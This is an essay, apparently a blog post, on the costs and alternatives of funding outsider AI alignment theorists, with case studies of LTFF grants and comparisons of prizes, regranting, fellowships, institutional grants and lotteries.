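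**A worked example** looks like the best thing to require of a theorist. Alexander often hears from people who want to detect fraud in science, and doesn't always expect much from them. Markus Englund stood out because he had already built his software, scanned 92 papers and found irregularities in five. A grantmaker could similarly ask a theorist to apply the theory to one small case and give a prediction that a rival theory doesn't make. Someone with a real theory can probably do this in a few evenings, and a reviewer can check it faster than a general argument. A chatbot can help produce a bad example too, but reviewers can point out a definite mistake much more easily than a vague one.

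Requiring a formal proof is too strict. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable language, which saves the referee's time, but a correct theorem may have nothing to do with real AI systems. The rule would also exclude people like Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain consists mostly of arguments about how it learns.

Requiring references would save a great deal of reading, but it would shut out the people the programme is for. It would also shift some of the work to the referees, who are often the same busy specialists who review applications. A funder could make references optional and use them to speed up applications, but it would then tend to read applications from well-connected people first.

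**Fees** discourage people who doubt their chances, but not the most deluded applicants. If 20 people apply for each grant, a $50 fee raises $1,000 per grant, a sixth of the lower reviewing cost. The fee would be hardest on people in poorer countries, from whom Linch wanted more applications. Refunding it for every serious attempt would reduce this burden, but somebody would have to decide which attempts are serious.

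**Limits on reapplication** are safer if they allow applicants to return with new work. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares applying for grants to a prisoner's dilemma. Each applicant gains by submitting more proposals, but if everyone submitted fewer, they might all have the same chances and save time. The LTFF allowed people to reapply once their application was substantially more competitive. For a theorist, that could mean a new result or an answer to the main objection. A flat ban would hurt outsiders who learn from a rejection, even though learning from criticism is one of the better signs of promise a reviewer has.

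Ranking theories together with other kinds of work can also reduce applications. Adda and Ottaviani find that when a panel combines two fields, the one that reviewers can judge more accurately gets most of the grants, because its best candidates stand out more. People in the field that is harder to judge then have less reason to apply. A funder that wants outsiders' theories therefore has a reason to give them a separate budget, even though it would have more applications to read.

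**AI screening** could cut costs the most, but there is little evidence on how well it works. Manifund's Manival uses language models to score applicants, with settings the user can change. One user tried it on an applicant they knew and was surprised by the low score. Manival had deducted points for missing information about the team's background, although the application included plenty. One error is not enough to estimate the error rate, but an outsider has nobody on the committee who knows them and would notice such a mistake.

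If an AI screen rejects 12 of every 20 applications, a person can spend five minutes on each of the 12 for about $100 per grant. That is small compared with the $5,000 cost of losing one good outsider in ten. The screen could also send applicants questions, for instance about a missing definition or how the theory differs from a similar published one. A good theorist can answer these in an hour, and the reviewer can start from the answers.

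## What can such a grant cost the funder's reputation and the grantee's career?

Most long-shot grants will fail however well a funder screens its applicants, and some will fail in public. The illustrative calculation for a $30,000 grant allows $5,000 for harm to the funder's reputation and $10,000 for harm to the theorist's career, but both figures were placeholders. Two disputes over LTFF grants help to test the figure for reputation.

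### The Harry Potter grant

In April 2019, in the same round as the grants to Srinivasan, Kunapuli and Girardo, the LTFF's managers recommended $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In this long fan novel by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, Harry investigates magic scientifically. Mikhail Yagudin wanted the organisers of two international mathematical olympiads for school students to give the books to about 650 participants, at $43 a copy. Oliver Habryka argued for the grant in the fund's announcement, writing that a substantial number of the community's top people had joined because of the novel, and that olympiad participants were very able and had made few commitments yet. He called the team the weakest part of the proposal, since he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him.

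The longest objection came from a commenter named Morgan, who saw no evidence that the novel would do more good than cheaper books about effective altruism or a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer, and doubted that olympiad winners needed lessons in reasoning. Morgan also thought the fund's rationale would put a newcomer off the whole movement. Another commenter worried that some recipients would find the novel badly written, or look down on fan fiction, and think less of the people behind the gift.

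Habryka replied that the organisers had read the novel and wanted to hand it out, but would not have handed out the alternatives. He wanted to help strong young mathematicians think better, and thought it would be wrong to recruit teenagers into a movement. He also argued that grantmakers should fund whatever they think most effective, even when their reasons are hard to convey, and then explain as much as they can. Another defender, Ben Pace, considered the books one of the safest bets in the round. Neither side had data on how the novel affects teenage readers.

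The LTFF was criticized for the grant but never made it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed the fund, had to approve each grant, and EA Funds reports that a private donor paid for the books before CEA had decided.

In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, Jonas Vollmer, who by then ran EA Funds, said that some of the April 2019 grants weren't good and that some of the critics had been right. He wouldn't say which grants, because naming them could hurt the recipients.

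### A video game that never appeared

In July 2022 the LTFF gave Lone Pine Games, a small company, $100,000 for a video game about the stop button problem, which is how to design an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of Past Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported finding no trace of the game. The post calculated that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives, and argued that donors expected the kind of rigour they got from GiveWell. It also criticised other grants, including some to independent researchers who had published no papers.

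The manager who had evaluated the game agreed that the grant looked bad in hindsight and said he probably wouldn't make it today. He had approved it when money was unusually plentiful, partly because of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and he noted that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of engineering at market rates. He wrote that anyone who wanted GiveWell's level of rigour should not give to the LTFF.

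In the same discussion, another fund staff member said he believed the developer had worked the promised hours. The fund hadn't paid in stages, and he was reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress unless both sides had defined good progress at the start. Agreeing on that definition could easily double the time an evaluation takes. The LTFF spends an average of about $310 evaluating each application, so the added expense would have been trivial for a $100,000 grant.

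### Which harms carry over to theory

Neither grant was for theory, and the theorists of 2019 attracted much less criticism than the books. After reading more than 180 comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement, one reader listed four grants, worth $138,000 in total, about which several people had unresolved concerns: the books, a forecasting platform, and two $20,000 grants to people without a specific project. Srinivasan, Kunapuli, Girardo and Turner received $30,000 each, so none of them was on the list. Anyone can have an opinion about Harry Potter, but few readers can judge whether the subject of Girardo's proposal, "the internal and external views of value synthesis", deserves $30,000. That obscurity protects a funder from ridicule without making the grants any better.

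The complaint about researchers with no papers does apply to theorists. One such theorist is unremarkable, but 30 of them in a public database look like waste. Each silent failure therefore probably does more damage than the last, which a fixed figure of $5,000 per grant doesn't account for.

**Lost donors** are the easiest harm to estimate in dollars. In the 2020 session, one participant said they didn't feel comfortable recommending EA Funds to friends outside the community, partly because of the April 2019 grants. The $500,000 loss assumed in the illustrative calculation would have been almost a third of the roughly $1.6 million in donations that the Long-Term Future Fund expected that year. A grant to a single obscure theorist is very unlikely to cause a loss that large. Donors who leave tend to give elsewhere, and if the funder thinks their new choice is half as good, it should count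 only half the money as lost. Some donors may trust a fund more after reading about its odd grants. One commenter in 2019 disagreed with several decisions but thought significantly better of the fund for documenting them so fully.

**Lost credibility for the field** harms other people, including researchers who had nothing to do with the grant. In the 2020 session, Asya Bergal's examples of harmful projects included careless approaches to policymakers, projects that attract bad press, and projects that fail so badly that they make it harder for the next person to try the same thing. A theorist who works quietly and has a dozen readers does none of these. The risk is much greater with someone who tells journalists that a respected fund is backing their solution to alignment. A funder should look for signs of such behavior before making the grant, because it can do little afterwards.

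**Apparent endorsement of a weak theory** is the harm most specific to these grants. Habryka asked readers to treat Turner's grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked, not of impact measures. If researchers he trusted hadn't supported the work, he would have worried that the grant would draw attention away from better approaches and spread philosophical assumptions he found dubious. Suppose a grant persuades ten researchers to spend a week each on a theory that yields nothing useful, and their time is worth $2,000 a week. The field loses $20,000 worth of research time, equal to two-thirds of the grant. Few exploratory grants attract that many readers, though, and a good theory needs the same kind of attention to be adopted.

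### Why the LTFF's managers stepped back

Caleb Parikh led the Long-Term Future Fund until it closed in August 2026. He said he stepped back partly because the grants he was most excited about often took disproportionate time and put CEA at risk. In the fund's closing post, his examples of legal risk are grants to individuals, to for-profit companies, and to work close to policy or advocacy. Other unusual grants put the reputations of CEA and effective altruism at risk. Parikh found that what CEA could handle increasingly influenced which grants he would consider.

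By his account, embarrassing grants did not end the fund. Most of what it paid for was well within CEA's limits. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable and described his unwillingness to work within it as a preference. He also gave other reasons for the fund's end: the managers had other work they found more valuable, he doubted that full-time grantmaking suits people who want to develop deep views about the field, and many more funders now support AI safety. CEA and EA Funds are trying to reduce the friction for the successor fund.

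Parikh's account suggests that the allowance for administration may be too low for unusual grants. In 2019 Habryka roughly estimated CEA's overhead at $2,000 per grant, mostly for staff time, the same amount as the placeholder in the illustrative calculation. If the overhead for an unusual grant is ten times as high, the break-even probability of a $30,000 grant rises from 1.08% to 1.44%. A stipend for a lone theorist is a grant to an individual, but a fairly simple one, so the true increase is probably smaller.

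The proposals that a manager stops considering are a different kind of loss. They don't appear in any fund's accounts, and nobody complains about them publicly.

### The cost of playing safe

In the 2020 session, one participant noticed that none of the LTFF's recent grants looked obviously dumb, and took this as a bad sign because managers with expertise and private information should sometimes like grants that look foolish to an informed donor. The participant added that quite a few of the April 2019 grants that had seemed most suspicious now looked good. Habryka agreed that the managers had felt pressure to make lower-risk grants, and thought this had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. He called the departure of Alex Zhu, who had backed three of the 2019 theorists, a great loss in this respect.

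A fund manager's incentives also favor caution. Critics will blame the manager for a visible failure, but they won't know about a theorist who never got a grant. One Long-Term Future Fund manager said, in answer to questions about the fund, that about twice as many people complained that it took too much risk as complained that it took too little.

With the illustrative figures, a $30,000 grant with a 1.5% chance of a hit has an expected benefit of $75,000 and a full cost of $54,200, including $5,000 for reputation. The expected reputational cost would have to exceed $25,800 to justify a refusal. That is equivalent to more than a 5% chance of losing $500,000, a risk few quiet theorists pose.

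Adam Gleave defended some caution, arguing that accountability generally improves organisations. He also thought it reasonable for donors to give less when they can't see what the managers see. He was right that relying on donors' trust has drawbacks, but a funder can reduce them in several ways while still making strange grants.

The most obvious way for a funder to protect its reputation is to publish its reasons for a grant. Habryka's explanations won a lot of praise, but they also gave critics more to attack, and he had to defend 14 of them. Several commenters feared that this would put people off becoming grantmakers, or discourage grantees from agreeing to a public write-up. One thought that a grant like the one for the books should be made privately or not at all. Secrecy looks like the worse option, because readers who later discover a hidden grant will wonder what else the funder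 has hidden. For a grant to a theorist, two paragraphs would be enough if they included the odds of success, because a funder that has already said a project will probably fail has less to explain when it does.

Disclaimers like Habryka's about Turner require almost no effort, but people who mention a grant rarely mention its disclaimer. A disclaimer also takes away some of the validation that lone theorists want.

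Private donors can make grants that would embarrass a public fund. With the applicant's permission, the LTFF's managers sometimes recommended a project to a private donor because CEA couldn't easily fund it, or because the case for it needed too much context to explain briefly in public. A referral protects a fund's reputation only if it comes before the announcement, which didn't happen with the books. It is also harder for others to learn from the results of privately funded grants, and an outsider with no rich acquaintances depends entirely on a manager to make the introduction.

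A separate budget would help donors know what they are paying for. Morgan had objected that the same fund couldn't both make risky grants and be the standard recommendation for newcomers. Vollmer was tentatively planning to split off a fund whose grants donors could easily understand, so that the other could rely on its managers' judgment. The participant who wanted stranger grants preferred something like Open Philanthropy's practice of letting grantmakers spend up to 10% of their budgets at their own discretion. A tenth of what the LTFF spent in the year to March 2023 would have paid for about 30 grants of $30,000. That is also close to the share that went to outsider theorists in 2019.

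### What the theorist gives up

A $30,000 grant pays for less than four months but can easily take up a year of the grantee's time, because most doctoral programmes admit students once a year and a theorist who is making progress will often live on savings to continue after the money runs out.

A job at an alignment group that year would have given the grantee colleagues to read drafts and a manager who could later give a reference. A doctorate offers a supervisor and a qualification that keeps its value if the theory fails, and a supervised programme offers a mentor for a few months. A theorist working alone gets none of these, but can pursue an idea that no employer or supervisor would allow.

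The LTFF's managers disagreed about whether the freedom was worth it. Gleave suspected that most independent researchers were less productive than they would have been at an organisation, although many had no such option. He had seen research taught successfully only through forms of apprenticeship. He also thought that working independently for long was much worse than working for an organisation if someone wanted a more traditional career later. Habryka thought that much of the intellectual work suited individuals and small teams, because online forums let them contribute without an organisation. Both had read many applications, but neither compared funded researchers with similar people who had taken jobs.

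Virtual research institutes can provide some of what a lone researcher lacks. Institutes such as the Ronin Institute and IGDORE administer academic grants for affiliated researchers, and such an institute can also act as a formal employer. An IGDORE board member told the Long-Term Future Fund's questioners that academic funding may still be hard to get without a doctorate or publications. Affiliation also doesn't provide a colleague to check proofs for errors.

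Some theorists' careers, such as those of Turner, Byrnes and Shimi, are easy to follow because they stayed in alignment. These careers turned out well, but they are a poor guide to everyone else's. Theorists who have left little public trace in the field may have good careers in something else.

Applicants also differ in how much they risk. Turner stayed enrolled in his doctorate, so he risked very little. Srinivasan had dropped out of MIT, but he had been a chief technology officer, and a software company would probably overlook a gap of a few months in his record. The person most at risk is a recent graduate with no work record who spends a year on a theory that employers can't assess.

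The job market also affects how much a grant could harm the grantee's career. In 2020 a participant in the question session said that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that failing to get one was weak evidence against a candidate. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason for funding independent work. Gleave thought that most safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year while mentoring new staff properly. He guessed that their growth would overtake the supply of new talent between 2023 and 2027.

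Later evidence about job prospects is mixed. The heavy demand for LTFF grants among MATS participants in late 2024 suggests that good training often didn't lead straight to a job. By August 2026, though, Parikh was describing funders looking for ways to spend billions of dollars from AI company employees, and Resolution planned to hire dozens of people. With more openings, anyone who could fill one gives up more by spending a year working alone, but the openings may make little difference to an outsider whose theory doesn't fit any team's plans.

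### What a grant can add to a career

Gleave thinks employers have good reasons to be cautious. Firing people hurts morale, and trial periods take up a lot of a supervisor's time, so organisations often pass over candidates who might be either excellent or hopeless. Having extra work to show after a grant helps programmers more than theorists, because few employers can judge a half-finished mathematical framework. A theorist who also writes a clear explanation or a small simulation will have something more useful to show.

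A grant can also spare the grantee a rushed job search. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 in April 2019 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy, after she left the research group AI Impacts. In EA Funds' published reasons for the grant, Habryka wrote that years of low salaries had left many researchers with little to live on when a job didn't work out, so they had to put short-term income first when they should have been building skills and finding the right place to work. McCaslin was already looking for a job, so the grant probably delayed her career very little.

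Bergal thought paying a smart person to test their fit for AI safety was a really good use of money, because a success means a lifetime of good research. An early negative result is also useful, since four months can reveal what might otherwise take several years of a doctorate to discover. Jeffrey Ladish, for instance, asked the LTFF in 2019 to fund five months of research on whether a project to help civilisation recover from a collapse was feasible. Habryka published his reasons for not recommending the grant. Ladish spent a couple of months on the question anyway, concluded that such a project would need resources on the scale of a state, and turned to other risks. A theorist is less likely to get such a clear answer, because a theoretical framework rarely fails outright.

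Funders can make it easier for grantees to stop early. An LTFF staff member wrote in the discussion of *Review of Past Grants* that grantees who felt they had underperformed often asked about repurposing or returning money. Returning everything leaves them with nothing to live on while they look for work. A funder could promise that anyone who stops early and explains why may keep one month's stipend, about $8,300 at the LTFF's typical rate, which costs less than funding two more months of work the theorist no longer believes in.

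### Pricing the lost work

The field loses something when a grant draws a person away from other useful work. The expected loss is

C = d × W

where d is the chance that the grant diverts the person and W is the value of the work they would have done, after subtracting what it would have cost to employ them. The table puts this loss in place of the $10,000 career cost in the illustrative calculation. All the figures are invented except the last W, which comes from Daniel Eth's tenfold researcher, whose work is worth about $1 million a year and who costs $100,000.

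| Theorist | d | W for one year | Career cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student who stays enrolled | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 | 0.93% |
| Newcomer who might get an entry-level job | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 | 1.08% |
| Tenfold researcher with a job offer | 20% | $900,000 | $180,000 | 4.48% |

The third figure is too high if the employer can easily find someone else. If its second choice does work worth 80% as much for the same salary, W is $200,000 and the break-even probability falls to 1.68%. This lower figure seems more realistic in a crowded job market.

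The field loses least from an exploratory grant when the applicant has little else to do, and most when many employers want to hire them. Sought-after applicants probably also have a better chance of producing a valuable result, so a funder shouldn't turn them away automatically. It should ask what they would do without the money. If they have a good job offer, a part-time grant or a later start date may let them take the job and still work on their theory.

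### Costs the applicant accepts

Theorists may also lose their own money. Coordinal Research's founder drew on savings at a rate of $60,000 a year, so the $50,000 loss assumed in the illustrative calculation for a career gap is plausible.

There is a good argument for leaving this loss out. An adult who understands the risks and takes the grant presumably thinks a year of freedom is worth the lost income. A funder that subtracts the income without adding the value of the freedom may refuse people for their own good when they would rather have had the chance. The argument doesn't apply to W, because the forgone work would have benefited other people, and the applicant can't consent for them.

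It also depends on the applicant understanding the risks, which the funder usually knows more about. The funder may put the chance of a hit at 1%, while the applicant takes the grant as a sign that experts believe in the theory. An applicant may also give up a job expecting a second grant. In the earlier example of staged funding with an informative check, only about 11 of every 100 people received one.

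Enthusiasm can also distort the choice. When Habryka reviewed a hotel in Blackpool that housed people working on effective altruism projects almost for free, he expected it to attract young, highly dedicated people who wanted guidance. He wrote in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 round that cultures built around such people are more likely to lead them to make drastic decisions they later regret, although he thought the benefits usually outweighed this risk.

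A reasonable compromise is to count W in full, but count the private loss only for people who would have declined if they had known what the funder knows. If the expected private loss is $10,000 and three in ten grantees would have declined, the funder should add $3,000 to the full cost. It can avoid most of that by telling applicants, before they resign from anything, how likely it thinks they are to succeed and how often it expects to fund a second grant.

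## Would another arrangement find the same theorists for less?

An exploratory grant pays a theorist before anybody knows whether the theory is any good, so the funder bears most of the financial risk and has to judge the proposal. Other arrangements shift the risk to the theorist or an investor, let somebody better informed do the judging, or leave part of the choice to chance, but they don't all reach the same theorists.

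### Prizes

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, ran a contest in 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Another contest, the AI Alignment Awards, followed in 2023. The organiser of a contest pays only the winners, so the theorist bears the risk.

Prizes cost the funder little, but entering is expensive for anyone who needs an income. If someone needs $25,000 to leave a job for three months, the prize would have to be $2.5 million to cover that on average with a 1% chance of winning, or $250,000 with a 10% chance. For a student who spends 20 hours on an entry, though, a 10% chance of $5,000 works out at $25 an hour. Prizes of an affordable size therefore mostly attract people who can work in their spare time. Many of them would have thought about the problem anyway, which lowers the counterfactual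 share.

The organiser also has to read the losing entries. On InnoCentive, about 245 scientists took part for every problem solved. If each had sent in an alignment theory, and the organiser had used the two-step review priced earlier at $930 per application, judging would have cost about $228,000 per success. Judging costs much less when a reader can check answers quickly, but few questions in alignment theory have answers like that.

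Contests also take up entrants' time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, imagines a one-year fellowship with 300 applicants who each spend a day applying. Together they use more research time than the fellowship pays for. A contest can easily use even more. If 245 people each spend a week on their entries, they use more than five years of working time. But the organiser sees how all of them think, so a funder that mainly wants to find good researchers could offer grants to the most promising losers.

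The biggest limitation of a contest is that the organiser chooses the question. Nikhil Kunapuli wanted to study ecosystems to learn about safe exploration, which would not have fit a contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

Bak-Coleman describes a contest that pays its finalists. The Laude Institute, launched by a venture capitalist, gives eight teams $250,000 each for six months, and the teams then compete for a $10 million round of funding. The funder bears the risk of the first stage, as with staged grants. Bak-Coleman objects that this runs science like a start-up accelerator and favours topics that industry prefers. The contest also gives finalists a reason to keep their ideas to themselves, which is a problem for theorists who need others to criticise and adopt their work.

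### Payment after the fact

A theorist without savings could still compete for a prize if an investor paid for the work in return for a share of the winnings, called an *impact certificate*. In Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024), applicants who had not received a direct grant from Scott Alexander could offer certificates to investors. Four funders, including the LTFF, had expressed interest in awarding the prizes, which is weaker than a promise to pay.

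The investor judges the project first, and the prize funder judges it about a year later with more evidence. Munn, Weinberg and Austin (2024) explain in *Invest in ACX Grants projects!* that investors could win money only for charity. Someone who put $100 into a project that won a prize worth twice its valuation would have $200 to donate.

The size of the prize depends on how unlikely success looked at the start. If a funder would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it pays $40,000 once the conference has gone well. By the same rule, theoretical work that would have received a $30,000 grant at a 1% chance of success earns $3 million if it succeeds, which is a third of what the LTFF spent in the year to March 2023.

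A year is also too short to recognise most hits. A commenter named Jason raised this objection about an applicant who wanted to study for a research degree, saying the applicant's impact might be clear in five to ten years but hardly in one. Saul Munn replied that a lot happens in a year, and that by then the student might have been rejected everywhere or might have published great research. He agreed, though, that these markets work best for projects about which a year reveals a lot. He expected investors to look for such projects, which gives them a reason to avoid theory.

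If a year's work is as revealing as the informative check in the earlier example of staged grants, a theorist who passes has a 7.5% chance of being good, up from 1%, so a certificate for a $30,000 project is worth $225,000. About 10.7 candidates in 100 pass. An investor who backed all 100 would spend $3 million and get back $2.4 million, assuming nobody wanted the other certificates. A charitable investor might accept that loss, but the arrangement would then only move the subsidy from one donor to another.

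Investors also need the prize funder to still exist when the theory matures, and the LTFF closed less than two and a half years after the trial began. Investors faced adverse selection too, because Alexander had already picked the projects he wanted to fund directly.

### Delegated judgement

With regranting, the donor still bears the risk, but individuals with their own budgets choose the grants. The 331 grants by Manifund's regrantors average about $15,400, well within the exploratory range. Only one regrantor has to be convinced, which helps an outsider with a single knowledgeable admirer but does little for one whom no regrantor has heard of.

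Regrantors don't always understand the theory either. *Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 Manifund grant to a fellowship programme for researchers from other disciplines. The donor, who worked at MATS, wrote that regrantors were well placed to support speculative basic research but that he didn't really know how to evaluate it himself. He preferred to defer to the programme's experts, so the judgment was delegated a second time.

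The *S-Process* is a system for organising this kind of deference. Andrew Critch and others developed it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn. Oliver Habryka's platform Lightcone Commons now offers it to other donors. Each evaluator ranks projects by where they would spend the next dollar, and moves on to another project once the money would do more good there. Each donor ranks evaluators in the same way, and can also rank projects directly.

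Donors who want to fund the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. Suppose one donor is giving $3 million and would pay up to $20,000 for a theorist, while another is giving $1 million and would pay up to $30,000. They share the first $20,000 as $15,000 and $5,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $10,000 alone. Nobody can veto a grant, so a strange theory can be funded if one strong supporter has enough money to give, even if its average score is poor.

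Habryka announced the first round in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) and expected it to pay out between $15 million and $25 million, including about $2 million from the LTFF. The 2% evaluator fee goes to the people whose advice the donors follow. Lightcone Commons has since settled the first round's grants.

In the 2025 round of Tallinn's fund, the same process produced large recommendations for some theorists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million in total, including $258,000 for John Wentworth's research, $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell's and $202,000 for James Payor's. Only five of the nearly 90 published recommendations were for $50,000 or less, and none of those five went to a named individual. The support for Wentworth was generous, but it came six years after his first LTFF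 grant, which was for $30,000.

The evaluators also disagreed widely. One panel recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, the fellowship programme, and another recommended $12,000. If funding had required enthusiasm from both panels, PIBBSS would have received very little.

Evaluators have little time to assess applicants they don't know. Habryka asks new evaluators for at least 40 to 50 hours of preparation and another 20 to 30 each round, and hopes to attract thousands of applications. Someone who spent 70 hours on 1,000 applications would have about four minutes for each. Evaluators may skip most applications, and the platform's staff give every one a first rating, but an unknown theorist still needs somebody to notice their application. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalled that he had worked well beyond the required hours for Tallinn's fund but still couldn't seriously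 investigate every application that looked exciting, and had to rely substantially on rules of thumb.

The fee makes this worse for small grants. An evaluator earns $18,000 for directing $900,000 to either one organisation or 30 theorists, but evaluating the theorists takes far more reading. For a single $30,000 grant, the 2% fee is $600, which pays for about an hour of the specialist's time at the $550 rate in the earlier example.

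The funders also share many of their evaluators. Mowshowitz and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, advised Tallinn's fund in 2025 and are on Lightcone Commons' list, as are Habryka and Caleb Parikh from the LTFF. Scott Alexander agreed to evaluate for Tallinn's fund in 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. If three funders refuse a theorist, the refusals may therefore reflect the judgment of only one or two readers.

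Direct grants on Lightcone Commons may suit outsiders better than its main rounds. A donor gives someone a budget to spend immediately, without a committee. If that person grants a theorist $10,000 and the next round also funds the theorist, the first $10,000 of the round's award refills the budget. Otherwise, the budget stays smaller. The grantmaker therefore learns within months whether others agree, although their agreement doesn't prove that the theory is good. However, Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that sending money to applicants in Russia or India is close to impossible.

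### Supervised places

A lone theorist often most needs somebody to find the flaws in their work. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) offers mentored summer fellowships and separate affiliate positions to people who can bring methods from other disciplines. Its alumni include Adam Shai, who uses ideas from computational mechanics to study what AI models represent, and Gabriel Weil, who works on how tort law could make AI companies liable for harm.

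The programme bears most of the financial risk and screens applicants closely. People who know PIBBSS well read applicants' CVs and letters, set them trial work and interview them, and mentors make the final choices for the summer fellowship. An open fund can't scrutinise applicants nearly as much. Mentoring is also expensive. Meeting a fellow for an hour a week for six months costs $14,300 if the mentor's time is worth $550 an hour, which is nearly half of a $30,000 grant.

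MATS is less suited to original theorists. *Why I funded PIBBSS* says that MATS chose people to fit its mentors' preferences, not for their own research ideas. Its main programme lasted 10 weeks, but the donor thought that people who connect theory with experiments ideally need 12 to 24 months to develop.

Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, wrote in the discussion that she wasn't entirely happy with its research outputs after the first two years. She had seen many theories that felt compelling but led to nothing tangible, because the theorists had no feedback from the world on whether they were making progress. PIBBSS therefore began to favour theories that could make testable predictions about real systems. Adam Scholl was sceptical, and found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that their work depended much on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Lucas Teixeira,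 the research director, replied that Carnot and Shannon had probably gained a good deal from contact with the industry around them.

Both could be right about different theorists. Someone like Kunapuli, who had a biological analogy but no test of it, would probably have gained from a mentor who insisted on a test. A theorist who thinks all the mentors share a mistake is unlikely to find a mentor who will accept them, and if they do, they may learn to stop mentioning the mistake.

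### Large institutional grants

The UK's AI Security Institute reaches other disciplines with much larger sums. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications to the first round of the institute's Alignment Project. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or less than 7.5% of applications. The average first-round grant must be below £450,000, because the project's £27 million is also due to fund a second round.

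Reviewers scored every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. Staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before experts and a moderation board chose the winners. Nearly three in five of the shortlisted projects were funded, which meant that few applicants wrote a full proposal without receiving funding.

Several winners are outsiders to alignment in the sense used here. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are economists who will apply the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, but both hold named chairs. UK AISI reports applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries and mentions no route for people without an institution. Even if individuals may apply, the team capability criterion puts a person with no team at a disadvantage. The public bears much of the risk, and presumably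 accepts it more readily when a university is answerable for the money.

### Drawing lots

Some science funders draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold, because they doubt that reviewers can rank the good ones. For outsiders' theories, a lottery would replace the most expensive part of the two-step review, in which the specialist picks a quarter of the proposals that the generalist forwards. Drawing that quarter at random would cut the cost of reviewing from $18,600 to $1,000 per grant.

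| Grant | Full cost with specialist | Full cost with lottery | Break-even with specialist | Break-even with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $69,300 | $48,200 | 1.39% | 0.96% |
| $5,000 | $35,800 | $14,700 | 0.72% | 0.29% |

To be worth the money, the specialist has to raise the average winner's chance of a hit by 0.42 percentage points. For a $30,000 grant at break-even, that means multiplying the chance by 1.44, and for a $5,000 grant, by almost 2.5.

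Whether specialists can do that depends on how well they distinguish between good proposals. In the earlier bell-curve model, with a reliability of only 0.2, a funder that takes the top-scoring twentieth of proposals finds 40% of the promising ones. If it instead picks a quarter of the top-scoring fifth at random, it finds about 18%. Ranking more than doubles the chance that a funded proposal is promising, which justifies using a specialist for the large grant but not quite for the small one. If reviewers can't agree at all about which proposals are best, as may be true in biomedicine, ranking adds nothing.

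A funder that runs a lottery can also learn what applicants do without a grant, which no alignment funder seems to know. The losers are comparable to the winners, so the funder can follow both groups and see how many losers found other money, did the work anyway or gave up. That would replace the guess of 0.5 for the counterfactual share with a measurement. Hits are too rare to compare between the groups, but a few dozen people in each might be enough to show whether grants keep theorists working.

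The drawback is that selecting by luck attracts more applicants, as Adda and Ottaviani's model predicts for any noisier selection. Winners also can't claim that experts preferred their theory, so the grant looks less like an endorsement but also gives them less validation.

### Matching the arrangement to the outsider

An established academic from another field should usually apply for an institutional grant. It pays for enough time to do serious work, and the university supplies colleagues. If the academic hasn't yet worked out how their methods apply to AI, a fellowship like PIBBSS is a cheaper first step.

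For a theorist like Steven Byrnes, whose public writing has already drawn serious responses, a regrantor or a direct grantor is probably best. A grantmaker who already knows the work doesn't have to evaluate it from scratch, and needing only one person's approval avoids the committee's dislike of novelty. The S-Process becomes more useful later, when the theorist needs a salary for several years and multiple donors can share it.

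Prizes suit a student or an engineer who can work in the evenings and has an answer to a question someone else has posed clearly. They are also the fairest option for a person with no connections, provided the judges read entries without names. Impact certificates suit very little theory. They would best suit a theorist who promises to settle one definite claim within a year, but a small grant is a simpler way to pay for that work.

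Every alternative except a lottery tends to miss people who have no institution, readers or savings and who have chosen their own problem, so an open application is still the most likely way to find them. The counterfactual share is highest for these people, but their chance of a hit is lowest, at perhaps 0.3% even when the proposal looks attractive. A $5,000 lottery grant breaks even at almost exactly that chance, if $5,000 is enough for them to do the work.
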